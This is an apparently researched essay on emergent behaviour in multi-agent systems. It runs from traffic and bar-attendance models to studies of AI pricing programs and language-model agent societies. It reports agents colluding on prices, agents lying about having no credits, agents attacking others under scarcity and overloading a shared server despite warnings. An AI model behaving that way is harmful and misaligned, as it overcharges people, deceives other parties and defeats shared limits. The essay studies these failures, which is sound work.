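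The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the principles that govern the parts. This definition makes emergence depend on the observer. Bedau sets observers' surprise aside, and Fromm, in *Ten Questions about Emergence*, thinks a definition probably needs neither surprise nor an observer.

Braess's paradox shows why surprise should be kept separate from weak emergence, which in Bedau's sense means behaviour that can be derived only by simulation. Most people are surprised that a new road can slow everyone down, but a few lines of arithmetic prove it, so the paradox is not weakly emergent. The fate of the R pentomino in Conway's Game of Life no longer surprises anyone who has looked it up, but deriving it still takes 1,103 steps of simulation.

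Self-organisation and emergence can each occur without the other. *Emergence Versus Self-Organisation* (De Wolf and Holvoet, 2005) defines self-organisation as a process in which a system acquires and maintains structure without external control. Emergence, in the paper's account, concerns patterns at the level of the whole that are new relative to the parts. A delivery fleet whose own dispatcher redraws the routes after a breakdown organises itself, but the new pattern is not emergent because it is written down in one of the fleet's parts, the dispatcher's plan. The pressure of a gas in a sealed box is emergent, but the gas is not becoming more ordered. The paper also requires emergent patterns to be "coherent", meaning only that they hold together over time. A traffic jam is coherent in this sense even if it scores badly on G.

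Fromm's *Types and Forms of Emergence* classifies emergence by the feedback in the system, particularly whether the behaviour of the whole affects the parts.

| Type | Feedback | Predictability | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, nominal | None from the whole to its parts | Predictable | The function of a clock |
| II, weak | Simple, positive or negative | Predictable in principle, not in every detail | Ants following a trail they have laid |
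| III, multiple | Many kinds, with learning and adaptation | Chaotic or not predictable | Cooperation that develops in a repeated prisoner's dilemma |
| IV, strong | Between whole systems | Not predictable in principle | The origin of life |

*Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) formalizes types I and II. In type I, how each part changes depends only on its own state, its inputs and the time, while in type II it also depends on the states of the other parts. *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues, 2024) places most multi-agent systems in types II and III. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses the types to sort dangers such as herding and tacit collusion among programs that trade electricity.

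The types help a designer ask what feeds back into what. The predictability column is only a rule of thumb, because some systems with many learning agents settle down reliably and some with only two agents never do.

### Inferring the system from its agents

Sifakis's warning that system properties cannot necessarily be inferred from the properties of single agents rests on an argument with three premises:

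1. What an agent does depends on what the other agents do.
2. A description of the agents taken singly leaves out how they are connected, meaning who affects whom, in what order and under which rules.
3. The same agents, connected differently, can form systems with different properties.

No method can infer a system's properties from descriptions of its individual agents alone. Bedau notes that someone who understands how a part behaves in isolation, or in a few simple settings, may still not know how it will behave in more complicated ones. In Braess's network, the same drivers, with the same wish to get home quickly, take longer once a new road opens, so facts about the drivers alone don't determine the travel time.

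The argument is valid, but its conclusion is weaker than people sometimes assume. It does not rule out inferring the system's behaviour from the agents and their connections together, as in the arithmetic for Braess's network. Bedau's definition addresses the further question of whether a shortcut exists once everything is known.

The second premise needs the most scrutiny. A complete specification of an agent would list its response to every possible situation, including every combination of actions by the others. De Wolf and Holvoet similarly write that collective behaviour is implicit in the behaviour of the parts, provided one studies the parts in context. Such a list may be feasible for a simple program, but nobody can write one for an agent that learns or is built on a language model. The tester has only a record of how that agent did in some trials. So in practice the argument is about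 how little tests of single agents can show.

Altmann and colleagues turn this into a formal test, using a specification that a system either meets or fails. Behaviour is emergent if checking the agents together gives a different result from checking each one separately and requiring all of them to pass. In one of their examples, two agents must go through the same door in opposite directions. Each has learned the shortest route on its own and meets the specification when checked alone. When they run together, they reach the door at the same moment and block each other permanently. In another example, an agent heads for a coin that a second agent is closer to, arrives too late, and then trails behind for the rest of the run without collecting anything. The agents trained separately and met only in the evaluation, as products from different vendors might.

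Sifakis describes a similar case on real streets, where a fleet of robotaxis blocked an intersection for hours. Each vehicle followed its own program, and none could clear the jam alone.

### Where inference works

Some systems can be predicted from their parts. The simplest case is the weight of a car, which is the sum of the weights of its parts. In a potential game, agents who improve their position one at a time always reach an equilibrium, whatever order they move in. Engineers can also prove some properties of large systems from the properties of their components.

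Suppose warehouse robots move on a grid, and each must reserve a square before entering it. The reservation system never gives the same square to two robots, and a robot keeps its square until it has left. If every robot always obeys these rules, no two will ever collide, because there is no collision at the start and no single step can create one. This proof holds for any number of robots, without simulation. The general method is called assume-guarantee reasoning. Computer scientists show that each component keeps its guarantee as long as the others keep theirs, then check that the guarantees fit together.

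But the same proof doesn't show that any robot reaches its destination. The two robots at the door could follow the reservation rule and still stand there forever. Ruling that out requires another condition, such as a fixed order of priority with room for the lower-ranked robot to back away.

Each of these cases adds the information that the second premise says is missing, so none of them refutes the non-inference argument. Weights add up however the parts are arranged, the potential exists because delays depend only on the number of users, and the reservation rule governs the interaction itself. A designer who wants a predictable system can therefore choose interactions whose effect on the whole system can be proved. Sifakis doubts that this will be enough, and considers comprehensive formal validation of autonomous multi-agent systems out of reach for now.

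### Why drivers may never reach equilibrium

With self-interested agents, the usual shortcut is to calculate a Nash equilibrium instead of running a simulation. Agents would stay at the equilibrium if they were already there, but the calculation doesn't establish whether they will reach it.

Suppose 4,000 drivers choose each morning between two identical roads. Each road takes 10 minutes plus 1 minute for every 100 cars. In equilibrium, each road has 2,000 cars and everyone takes 30 minutes. One day an accident sends 2,400 cars along the north road and 1,600 along the south road, so the times are 34 and 26 minutes. The next morning, some drivers from the slower road switch, and the larger the difference in times, the more of them switch.

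If k drivers switch for each minute of difference, and the north road has e cars above 2,000 one day, it will have e × (1 − k/50) above 2,000 the next. A negative value means the south road is busier.

| Drivers who switch per minute of difference | Cars on the north road over four days |
|---|---|
| 25 | 2,400, 2,200, 2,100, 2,050 |
| 75 | 2,400, 1,800, 2,100, 1,950 |
| 100 | 2,400, 1,600, 2,400, 1,600 |
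| 110 | 2,400, 1,520, 2,576, 1,309 |

With 25 or 75, traffic approaches the equilibrium. With 100, it swings back and forth forever. With 110, the swings grow until all 4,000 drivers use the same road each day, alternating between the two. Their journey then takes 50 minutes, while the empty road would take 10.

The roads, the drivers' utilities and the equilibrium are the same in every row. The rows differ only in how many drivers react to the previous day's traffic, and the description of the game does not include that number. Because this is a potential game, drivers who switched one at a time would always settle. They fail to settle here because they all respond at once to information that their own response makes out of date.

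### Arthur's bar problem

In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, the economist Brian Arthur (1994) turns a similar situation into a famous puzzle about El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that had Irish music on Thursday nights. He imagines 100 people who decide independently each week whether to go. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 come. The people cannot communicate, and they know only how many came in past weeks. Each person goes if they expect fewer than 60 and otherwise stays at home.

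There are many reasonable ways to forecast attendance from past attendance, but no single correct one, because the right method depends on which methods the others use. If all 100 people expect 30 to attend, they all go, and if they all expect 80, nobody does. At the bar, acting on a shared forecast makes it wrong because people want to do the opposite of what most others do. When agents instead want to match one another, as with driving on the left, acting on a shared forecast makes it come true.

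Arthur simulated the bar on a computer. He wrote several dozen simple predictors, such as "the same as last week", "the average of the last four weeks" or "67", and gave each simulated person a random set of them (6, 12 or 23, for example). Every week, each person acted on whichever of their predictors had been most accurate so far, then updated the accuracy records for all of their predictors.

Average attendance always converged to 60. About 40 per cent of the predictors in use forecast attendance above 60 and 60 per cent forecast attendance below it, although the predictors themselves kept changing. Arthur compares this to a forest that keeps its outline while individual trees come and go. He explains that if 70 per cent of the predictors in use forecast high numbers for a while, only about 30 people would come, and predictors that had forecast about 30 would gain credit, which would bring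 the average back towards 60. Regular cycles disappeared because anyone who noticed one would act on it and break it up.

An observer can therefore forecast average attendance without knowing who will go. But an average of 60 doesn't mean that people enjoy themselves. If each person independently went with a probability of 0.6, attendance would also average 60, and the bar would be too crowded in more than half of all weeks. The best arrangement would have 59 people at the bar every week.

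Arthur considers a case where everyone has the same set of predictors. They would all rank the predictors the same way and act on the same one, so attendance would be either 0 or 100. A hundred copies of one program with the same data would do the same, unless something made them differ.

Arthur expected that more intelligent predictors would not change his results in any important way, but this is less certain than he thought. In a later simulation where the predictors evolved through variation and selection, the system showed no tendency to settle into a long-run equilibrium. According to Arthur's *The El Farol Bar Problem*, Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang generalised the bar problem into the Minority Game in 1997, and Wolpert and Tumer used a bar with seven nights to test private utilities.

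### Learning that cycles or becomes chaotic

Drivers who react only to what happened the day before are rather simple agents. Whether agents who learn from long experience do better depends on the game and on how they learn.

*Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) studies two players learning rock-paper-scissors. Each player gradually shifts towards moves that have done better than that player's average. The only equilibrium is for both to play each move a third of the time. The learners circle this equilibrium without approaching it, because when one favours rock, the other drifts towards paper, which pushes the first towards scissors, and so on.

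When ties are worth nothing, these orbits are regular. Sato and colleagues then gave one player a small payoff for each tie and took the same amount from the other, which kept the game zero-sum (one player's gain was always the other's loss). Some orbits became chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting point grow exponentially. Of the five starting points whose figures they list, three gave chaos when ties were worth 0.25, and four did when ties were worth 0.5. Regular and chaotic starting points lie so close together that one cannot predict which behaviour a given start will produce.

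Long-run average payoffs were nevertheless the same as in equilibrium, but payoffs fluctuated more from round to round. A designer could therefore use the equilibrium here as a guide to average payoffs, but not to their stability.

Sato and colleagues argue that chaos matters more than regular cycles because real players would notice a regular cycle and exploit it. Cycles therefore suggest that the learning rule is too crude to represent a person. Chaotic play gives the opponent little to exploit. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end up either in equilibrium or in chaos.

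To find out how common such behaviour is, Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated two-player games at random, with 50 moves for each player. Each player keeps a score Q for every move and updates it by the rule

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + the move's expected payoff,

and then plays each move with a probability proportional to e^(βQ). The number α is the rate of forgetting, and β is how strongly the player favours high scores. When games were close to zero-sum and players forgot quickly, play usually settled down. When the two players' payoffs were unrelated and memories were long, it usually cycled or became chaotic. Payoffs in the chaotic games had quiet periods broken by bursts of large changes, much like prices in financial markets.

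So a longer memory made learning less stable. Galla and Farmer note that estimates from experiments with people put real learning near or inside the chaotic region, although most of those experiments used games with only a few moves. Their own games had random payoffs, unlike auctions and road networks, which people design for a purpose. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) finds that complicated behaviour becomes more likely as the number of players rises. With many players, play in competitive games tends to cycle or become chaotic, while cooperative games tend to have many resting points. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) reports chaos even with just two players and two moves each.

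*Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) shows that whether agents converge to an equilibrium can depend on a detail of their learning rule, even in congestion games, which should be more predictable because they are potential games. Under multiplicative weights, an agent multiplies the probability of each option by a factor that is smaller the higher the option's cost, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the factor is 1 − ε × cost, with ε small enough to keep it positive, the agents converge to an equilibrium. If it is (1 − ε) raised to the power of the cost, they may cycle or behave chaotically, even with two agents and two options.

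Cycling can occur with just two copies of a program, each choosing one of two links. A link delays its users by 10 seconds for every program on it. If both copies choose the first link with probability 0.9, they expect a delay of 19 seconds there and 11 on the second. With ε = 0.423, each second of expected delay multiplies a link's probability by 0.577, so the 8-second difference multiplies the odds in favour of the first link by about 1/81. The odds change from 9 to 1 in favour to 9 to 1 against, then back again in the next round. The average delay is 18.2 seconds, compared with 15 if both chose either link with equal probability and 10 if they used separate links. This is worse than in any equilibrium of the game, so the game's price of anarchy doesn't bound the copies' delay. The cycle also depends on the programs being exact copies. If their probabilities differ slightly at the start,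 the difference roughly doubles each round, which can lead them to separate links.

### What the hardness of finding equilibria implies

Agents might instead try to calculate an equilibrium. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one, if players may choose at random. His proof gives no fast way to find one. In 2006, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou showed that finding one is PPAD-complete for games with several players, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended the result to two-player games.

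PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution. In the standard example, one is given the start of a path in an enormous but finite network of one-way paths that never branch or merge, and must find an end. The path must end somewhere because the network is finite, but following it may take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem's description. Finding a Nash equilibrium is at least as hard as every problem in this class, and most computer scientists believe that no method solves all of these problems quickly.

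If no computer can quickly find a Nash equilibrium in every game, then no realistic way of learning or bargaining can quickly lead agents to one in every game, because a computer could simulate the agents. This is a serious objection to treating equilibrium as a universal prediction.

The hardness result concerns the hardest cases in a class of games, so it doesn't show that any particular game is hard. There are fast ways to find an equilibrium in many games, including all two-player zero-sum games. Nor does the result explain the chaos in rock-paper-scissors, where agents can fail to reach an equilibrium that is easy to compute. Agents can also reach an equilibrium in a game that belongs to a hard class. Even when an equilibrium is hard to compute, an observer may be able to predict the agents' behaviour, for example if it follows a cycle.

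Correlated equilibrium is a less demanding concept than Nash equilibrium. A mediator, such as a traffic light, recommends an action to each agent, and no agent gains by ignoring its recommendation. Computers can find a correlated equilibrium quickly when the game's payoffs fit in a table, and some simple learning rules bring the long-run pattern of play close to the set of these equilibria. A designer who can send recommendations therefore avoids much of the difficulty of computing an equilibrium.

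### Pricing programs that learned to collude

Learning agents sometimes settle on an outcome that nobody asked for. In the best-known example, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated a market in which two firms sold similar products and each used a program to set its prices. The programs used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the long-term value of each action in each situation. They could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the prices that both firms had charged in the previous round. They could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate or given them any information about the market.

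Each unit cost 1 to make. With ordinary competition, the equilibrium price in a single round was about 1.47, and a cartel would have charged about 1.92. The programs usually settled on prices in between. Their profit above the competitive level was typically 70 to 90 per cent of what a perfect cartel would have gained. In a representative setting, the share was 85 per cent with two firms, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four.

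High prices alone don't show collusion, because the programs might have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. To check, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and over the next few rounds both returned to roughly their earlier prices. In most cases the punishment made the original cut unprofitable. Human cartels sustain themselves with the same kind of punishment, but these programs learned it by trial and error.

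Testing either program alone would not have revealed this, because a seller without competitors has nobody to punish. As with the price cartel, the coherence of the outcome depends on whether G includes the buyers. The outcome is also hard to address under competition law, which in most countries forbids agreements between sellers but not high prices as such.

One objection is that the programs learn slowly. They took about 850,000 rounds on average in the representative setting, or more than two thousand years at one price change a day. Firms could train their programs in simulation first, as Calvano and colleagues suggest. But *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2022) found that programs tend to adapt to the rival they trained with, and that collusion broke down when they met a different one.

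Other researchers doubt that the programs' apparent strategy explains the high prices. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, attribute such prices to incomplete exploration, meaning that the programs stop experimenting before they learn what undercutting would earn. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, found that prices depend heavily on how the programs learn. Programs that updated only the value of the price they had just charged ended up with high prices, while those that also worked out what every other price would have earned ended up close to competitive prices. Buyers pay too much under either explanation, but the remedies differ. A regulator could address incomplete exploration by setting standards for how pricing programs learn, whereas a real strategy of punishment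 might persist even if the programs learned better.

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no list of stations that used pricing software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices. Profit margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In local markets with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted. This is what one would expect if the software weakens competition, and it is hard to explain if the software merely helps each station understand its customers. The study doesn't show how the programs weaken competition, or whether they punish price cuts as the simulated programs did. Researchers have since repeated the simulated pricing experiments with language models as the sellers, which don't need long training before they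 start to set prices.

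## How groups of language-model agents behave

The pricing programs that learned to collude had a private utility, long-run profit, which their designers wrote into them. A language model gets most of its abilities from learning to predict text, and further training teaches it to give answers that people prefer. When a company uses the model as a seller, the profit goal usually comes from a sentence in the prompt. Researchers disagree about whether an agent with such a goal is self-interested, and the answer affects how to interpret experiments with these agents.

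### Do these agents have interests?

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, count an agent as having its own objective if it can pursue that objective even when doing so conflicts with the aims of other agents or of the whole system. A planner, an executor and a reviewer that write software together fail this test because they have different jobs but share one goal. A trading agent that tries to maximise its own profit passes, even if every other agent in the market has the same instruction.

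In *Same Method, Different Task*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) argue that cooperation and defection exist only for parties that could gain by acting against the group. A model that predicts text neither gains nor loses from how the events in the text turn out. The text shows what people did, but rarely what they would have gained by doing something else. So a model can learn to describe a conflict of interest well without being in one. Downes and colleagues call such agents "disinterested".

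Language models often cooperate more than their stated payoffs justify. The usual explanation is that companies train models to be helpful. But researchers found that in one open model, Llama-3-8B, the tendency to cooperate was stronger before the model was trained to follow instructions than after. This suggests that the tendency comes from the original training text, at least for that model in the one game they studied.

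Downes and colleagues also ran an experiment with 540 agents, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon Nova Pro. Groups of four drew materials from a shared store for eight rounds, and each agent could take up to 36 units per round. In one version, what an agent took did not affect it later. In another, each agent started with a reserve of 50 units, added whatever it took, lost 20 units per round, and dropped out permanently if the reserve reached zero. Surviving all eight rounds required 160 units, and the reserve covered 50, so an agent had to take an average of 13.75 units per round.

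After the game, the agents said how much they would take for each amount the others might take. When the others took little, Llama agents without a reserve said they would take 30 units or more, while those with a reserve said about 18. Nova agents also said they would take less if they had a reserve, but the reserve made no difference to Claude agents' answers. Between 22 and 32 per cent of the agents with a reserve went bankrupt, depending on the model. No surviving agent in any version chose to take the maximum regardless of what the others did. In a similar test with people, based on a different game, about 30 per cent were free riders.

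Downes and colleagues report a flaw in their experiment. The store granted every request in full and never ran out, so no agent's choice affected another. This makes the bankruptcies the most interesting result, because the bankrupt agents could have saved themselves by taking more without harming anyone. Their restraint fits the prompt's story about a shared store that can collapse better than it fits the payoffs they faced. But a person who badly wanted to survive might also have held back after hearing that story, and some agents may have miscalculated. The experiment contained no social dilemma, so it can't show how these agents behave in one.

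There is clearer evidence that some agents follow their payoffs. In one experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), one agent's job was to pick items from shelves in a simulated warehouse, and another's was to pack them. Agents gained 10 points for each completed operation and lost 0.1 for each idle second. The packer worked faster than the picker, so it often had nothing to pack. When the packer ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, it took over some of the picking in nine of ten runs. When it ran on GPT-4o mini, it kept to packing in every run, and in one run its score fell to −18.8 while it waited. Other researchers have found that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 cooperate far less in public goods games than some older kinds of model, and CoopEval, which the next section describes, found that recent models tend to defect.

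These findings are consistent with Downes and colleagues' view that better reasoning helps a model act on the payoffs it has been told about but doesn't give it any payoffs of its own. Whether an agent has its own payoffs often makes no difference to a designer. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns only choices, so an agent that always chooses as if it wanted profit does the same harm to others as one that does want it. The difference matters when the agent's role and its payoffs favour different actions. For example, a designer who predicted the bankrupt agents' behaviour from their payoffs would have been wrong.

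An experimenter can separate role-play from interest by keeping the story in the prompt the same, changing the real payoffs, and seeing whether the agents follow the story or the payoffs. Downes and colleagues propose a version of their experiment in which the store really can run out, and a control in which agents keep the same accounts but don't drop out. They predict that only agents trained on the consequences of their own choices will show a human-like mix of cooperators, free riders and punishers.

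Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, define stakes by behaviour instead. An agent has a stake in something if it acts differently when that thing is under threat. Some stakes come from the prompt and disappear with it. Others, which they call "emulated", come from training and should show up even without a payoff in the prompt. In one simulation they discuss, agents were told only that they would die if their energy fell below zero. Under extreme scarcity, the strongest models attacked other agents, in some cases at rates of over 80 per cent. Anagnou and Salge read this as a survival-like stake, though they consider the evidence weak. They also suggest checking whether harsher penalties change what agents do or only how they apologise.

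### Collusion, queues and a race for computing power

Huang and colleagues tested 15 ways groups of agents might go wrong. In their pricing experiment, three agents sold identical goods that cost 10 to make. In each of ten rounds, the agents posted prices and could message each other, and the cheapest seller made the sale. The prompts didn't mention coordination. Huang and colleagues counted a run as collusive if prices rose over the ten rounds or stayed high.

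| What the prompt contained | Collusive runs |
|---|---|
| The rules and the goal of maximising profit | 1 of 5 |
| The same, plus advice to value long-term returns | 0 of 5 |
| The same advice, plus a patient, reward-seeking persona | 3 of 5 |

The persona seems to encourage collusion, but the numbers are small. If three collusive runs were distributed at random across the last two groups, all three would fall in the same group one time in six. Huang and colleagues also classified runs by their prices alone, without checking whether the sellers would punish a price cut the way the Q-learning programs did. Their sellers could talk to each other, unlike the Q-learning programs.

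In another experiment, agents A, B and C shared a GPU, the kind of processor that runs AI models. Each had a job with a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage. The first 20 hours on the GPU cost $30 each, and later hours cost $150 each. Each agent started with $180, just enough for its first stage at the low price, and earned $500 on finishing that stage. The agents queued in the order A, B, C. An agent that finished a stage went to the back of the queue and could move one other agent to the front.

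In four of six trials, A moved C ahead of B. The reason A gave was sometimes "Creating an ally" and sometimes unsettling its competitors at no cost to itself. C usually did the same for A. When the move was free, A and C tended to use up all 20 cheap hours between them, and B couldn't finish its job. When the move cost $80, the alliance ended once A had finished both its stages.

Huang and colleagues count B's exclusion as a failure, which it is if G requires that every agent get a fair share. If G is the number of finished jobs, however, the alliance was the best possible outcome, and the $80 fee made things worse. The three jobs needed 30 hours, more than the cheap hours available. If everyone had kept to the queue, each agent would have finished its first stage, and only two cheap hours would have been left. The second stage would then have cost $600, and each agent would have had only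 $500, so no jobs would have been finished. The alliance finished two jobs, but with the fee, only A finished.

The third experiment was a true social dilemma. Five agents shared a server with a capacity of 20 units, and each could request between 2 and 8. If the requests totalled 20 or less, each agent got what it asked for. If they came to a higher total T, each agent got its request multiplied by (20/T)². If all five asked for 4, each got 4, and if all five asked for 8, each got 2. Yet asking for 8 was always best for a single agent. Asking for 8 instead of 4 got it 5.6 instead of 4 when the others asked for 4, and 2 instead of 1.2 when the others asked for 8.

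Some prompts prioritized the quality of the agents' own work, some prioritized staying within the server's limit, and some gave both goals without ranking them. The agents overloaded the server least when the prompt didn't prioritize their own work, but no prompt eliminated the overload. Some agents refused to ask for less even though they received a report on the overload after every round.

Huang and colleagues conclude that warnings and appeals to fairness are often not enough when nothing in the environment enforces them. The server experiment gives this conclusion some support because a prompt explicitly put the limit first. The pricing and GPU experiments give it less support because neither comparison tested a warning. The pricing prompts differed in how much they encouraged patience, and the GPU trials differed in the fee. Even in the server experiment, selfishness may not have caused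 the failure, since agents that all want to stay within a limit still have to settle who will ask for less, and by how much.

### Five worlds with the same start

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) put ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days. The agents had roles such as scientist, explorer or conflict mediator, and more than 120 tools for moving, talking, trading credits and writing. They died if they ran out of energy. They could propose laws at the town hall, which passed with 70 per cent of the vote. The town's rules banned theft, violence, arson and deception, but nothing enforced them.

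Akkil and colleagues ran five such worlds, which differed only in the models behind the agents. In each of the first four, all ten agents used the same model, with a different model for each world. The fifth had a mixture of all four models.

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Votes | New articles in the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 332, with 98% in favour | 32 |
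| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose steadily throughout | A moderate number | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Rose fast until all the agents were dead, within four days | Few | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Very few | None | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237, with a rapid rise and then a plateau | The most of any world | 15 |

The GPT-5-mini agents rarely harmed each other, but they didn't work together either. Agents in this town could die only by running out of energy or by a vote, and nobody voted, so these agents must have died by running out of energy. If G includes survival, the town failed despite being peaceful.

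The Claude world looks best in the table, but it also had the most confirmed lies. In 18 cases, an agent asked others for help, saying it had no credits left, when the town's accounts showed that it had some. Its votes were 98 per cent in favour, which also suggests little real debate. Akkil and colleagues class anything above 85 per cent as rubber-stamping. How well this world did depends on whether G measures crimes, honesty or the quality of decisions.

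Some models behaved differently in the mixed world than in worlds where every agent ran the same model. Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, meaning that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the norms of those around it. Crimes made up 4.6 per cent of the Grok agents' actions in the Grok world but 0.4 per cent in the mixed one, a change large enough to take seriously. The Claude agents' share rose from zero to 0.04 per cent, but that is three crimes in 8,168 actions, too few to support any conclusion. Agents with the same model also differed greatly within the mixed world. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes, and a third committed three.

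These figures come from one run of each world. Akkil and colleagues report that other runs ended in much the same way, though with different numbers. For *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt the town and ran it 79 times with Grok agents, mainly to test ways of enforcing rules, which a later section covers. They found that runs with identical rules differed greatly. In one of their studies, a single agent committed at least 86 per cent of all crimes, and they attribute its behaviour to its prompt. Much of the violence in a town of Grok agents may therefore come from one character description rather than from the model in general.

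### A boom that didn't reach wages or prices

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulated the lakeside district of Pokhara, a tourist town in Nepal, with 762 businesses and 100 agents. In most runs the agents used the model Qwen3.8-27B. They worked shifts and bought things, and some owned businesses, where they could set prices and wages. The simulation tracked every rupee, so the researchers could see where money went when more tourists came.

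When tourists arrived 12 times as often, business revenue rose to 4.6 times its former level. About 1.5 times as many businesses made sales, and each took in about three times as much. But total wages rose by only 3 per cent, which could be chance, so they fell from 90 per cent of revenue to 20 per cent. Owners changed just 0.3 per cent of the 3,981 menu prices.

Self-interest could explain the wages but not the prices. An owner who wants profit has no reason to pay more if the staff keep turning up, but would normally try charging more when customer numbers grow. Yet agents used the price-setting tool only about 18 times in a typical run, out of some 28,000 actions, so prices could do little to guide anyone's decisions. Regmi and colleagues point out that menus in their town were rigid partly by design, and they didn't test whether a reminder to the owners would have changed the result.

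Money given directly to agents didn't circulate either. The researchers gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 agents picked at random. After 311 simulated hours, these agents still held 96.7 per cent of the money. Human households typically spend an estimated 20 to 50 per cent of a windfall.

Some results also depended on how long the simulation ran. After two weeks, the correlation between the agents' first and last wealth rankings was 0.96, so a researcher who stopped there would have concluded that wealth in this town was almost fixed. The correlation was 0.83 after 12 weeks and 0.75 in the only run that lasted 26 weeks.

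### Trading on behalf of people

The agents in the pricing and GPU experiments worked only for themselves, but in practice agents will often act for people, as the assistants competing for meeting rooms did. Microsoft researchers built a simulated market for such agents, Magentic Marketplace (2025), where assistants shop for customers and other agents sell for businesses. They tested models including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best models came close to the maximum total benefit for customers, but only when the search tool returned ideal results, and they did much worse as the market grew.

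All the models also strongly tended to accept the first offer they received. Replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. Each assistant was failing its own customer, so the problem doesn't come from a conflict of interest between customers. The price of anarchy excludes such failures because it assumes every agent makes the best choice for itself.

However, if the first offer usually wins, businesses have a reason to spend money on speed instead of quality, which could create a conflict between them. Anagnou and Salge describe a race of this kind between trading firms, which cut a signal's round trip between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 8.5. The firms' spending left the trading opportunities in place and only raised the speed needed to win them.

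In Anthropic's Project Deal (2026), Claude agents spent a week buying and selling real belongings for 69 of the company's employees, each of whom had a budget of $100. The agents negotiated with each other without asking for approval, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market in which some people's agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. People with the stronger model got better results, but those with the weaker one didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. Instructions to negotiate aggressively made little difference.

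If G is the total gain from trade, it doesn't matter that one person's agent paid a few dollars too much, because another person received the money. But it matters a great deal if G includes fairness. People who don't notice a disadvantage also won't complain or switch to a better agent. The market was also an easy one, since the traders were colleagues, the sums were small, and nobody seems to have been trying to cheat the agents.

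### Conventions without a leader

Agents that gain by matching each other can agree on a convention without anyone proposing it. Ashery and colleagues (2025) tested this with the naming game, which Anagnou and Salge describe in detail. In each round, two randomly chosen agents out of 24 each picked one of ten names. Both gained 100 points if they picked the same name and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents could see only their own last five meetings and didn't know they belonged to a larger group.

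If everyone chose at random, a pair would match one time in ten, and each agent would lose an average of 35 points a round. Once everyone uses the same name, each agent gains 100 points a round. The groups reliably settled on a shared name, which could differ between runs. They settled on some names more often than others, even though single agents showed no preference for those names, so the bias came from the interaction between agents.

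A follow-up study by Flint and colleagues (2026) found that group size determines how much chance matters. They tested four models on pairs of competing words, and simulated the large groups with simple agents that chose words with the same probabilities as the models. Either word could win in small groups, but above a certain size, every group that agreed settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. So someone who knows how the agents respond to each other may find it easy to predict a large group's convention, but a small group's convention depends on which agents happen to meet first.

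Many agents can interact without influencing each other much, as Moltbook shows. Moltbook is an online forum, launched in January 2026, where AI agents write posts and comment on each other's. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that the average content of the posts soon stabilised, but that individual agents hardly adapted to the agents they interacted with. No agent kept its influence for long, and the agents didn't come to agree on whom to follow. The study concludes that scale and frequent interaction don't produce a society by themselves, and attributes the result partly to the lack of a shared memory.

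Another possible reason is that an agent on Moltbook usually loses nothing if it ignores a reply, whereas agents in the naming game lost points whenever they failed to match and could remember who had chosen what. The two settings differ in many other ways, though, and people can tell their agents what to post on Moltbook, so this explanation needs a direct test. Lee and colleagues argue that a society needs not only many agents in contact with each other but also individual objectives, shared rules and agents that make their own decisions, and that no existing system fully meets all these conditions.

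### The model, the rules and chance

The clearest way for a designer to find out which part of a system to change is to vary one part at a time, as Regmi and colleagues did in their simulated town. When they replaced Qwen3.8-27B with gpt-oss-20b, every outcome they measured changed. Median wealth fell by 23 per cent, and 62 per cent more agents moved from one fifth of the wealth ranking to another. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, but they compared only six matched pairs of runs and could have missed an effect.

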